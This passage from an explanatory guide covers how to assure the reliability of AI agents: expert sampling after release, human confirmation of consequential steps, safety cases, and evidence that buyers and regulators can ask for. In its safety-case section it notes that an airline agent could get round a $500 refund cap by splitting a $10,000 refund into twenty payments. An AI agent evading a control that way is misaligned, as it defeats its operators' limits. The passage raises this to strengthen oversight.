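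Monitoring has to continue after full release, because both the system and its users change. The most informative method is to have experts check a random sample of outputs, rather than rely on users' complaints. If experts find no errors in 3,000 sampled answers a month, the failure rate that month was probably below 0.1%, regardless of how many people used the system. This assumes that the experts can recognise errors and that the sample includes every kind of use.

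For agents, reviewers can concentrate on the steps that change something, such as paying a refund or cancelling a booking. Cuadron and colleagues found that these make up only 14% to 18% of steps. For one Claude model on the airline test, each extra or missing step of this kind cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. Asking a person to confirm these steps would interrupt the agent about once every six steps, though people may start approving the requests without reading them.

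### A written safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It matters most when testing alone can't show that the system fails rarely enough. For example, an airline may want to be sure that its agent will never pay out $10,000 by mistake. To show by testing that this happens less than once in a million requests, the airline would need to run three million requests without such a payment. But if separate software blocks every refund above $500, the airline mainly has to show that this simple limit works and that the agent can't bypass it.

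The airline's safety case might set out the limit, the agent's test results, the checks on smaller refunds and the plan for withdrawing a bad update. It would also list the assumptions behind each piece of evidence, for example that customers in the test made the same kinds of request as real ones. The case can only address failures that someone has thought of. The limit would not stop an agent from splitting one $10,000 refund into 20 payments of $500, and the case would miss this if nobody had considered it. Someone independent of the developer should therefore look for failures that the case leaves out.

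### What to ask of a developer

The developer usually knows most about the system, but the buyer knows which failures would be costly. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the companies deploying agents should define what counts as a dangerous failure, since the answer depends on their industry, customers and regulations. Princeton University recommends repeating the tests regularly in case performance gets worse without anyone noticing. A buyer could reasonably ask for:

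- the number of independent tasks, the number of failures and the upper bound on the failure rate, for the exact version on offer
- results on a sample of the buyer's own work that the developer has not seen, with several runs of each task
- records of the failed runs and of a random sample of successful ones
- a list of the tests that the developer repeats after each update, and of any older evidence it still relies on
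- prompt reports of serious failures at other customers, with enough information about total use to calculate a rate

A buyer who needs an agent to fail at most once in 1,000 uses can ask the developer for evidence that it has completed 3,000 varied tasks without a failure. If the developer has evidence for only 500, the buyer can restrict the agent to work that a person reviews until it has completed the other 2,500 without a failure.

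Regulators can't wait for complete proof either. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before widespread use, and rules designed to change as evidence comes in, with safety review boards meeting on a fixed schedule. Under UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, developers must provide a safety case, but the standard doesn't set a pass mark or an acceptable level of risk. A regulator that relied on it would still have to choose a maximum failure rate for each kind of harm and decide how much new evidence to require after each update.
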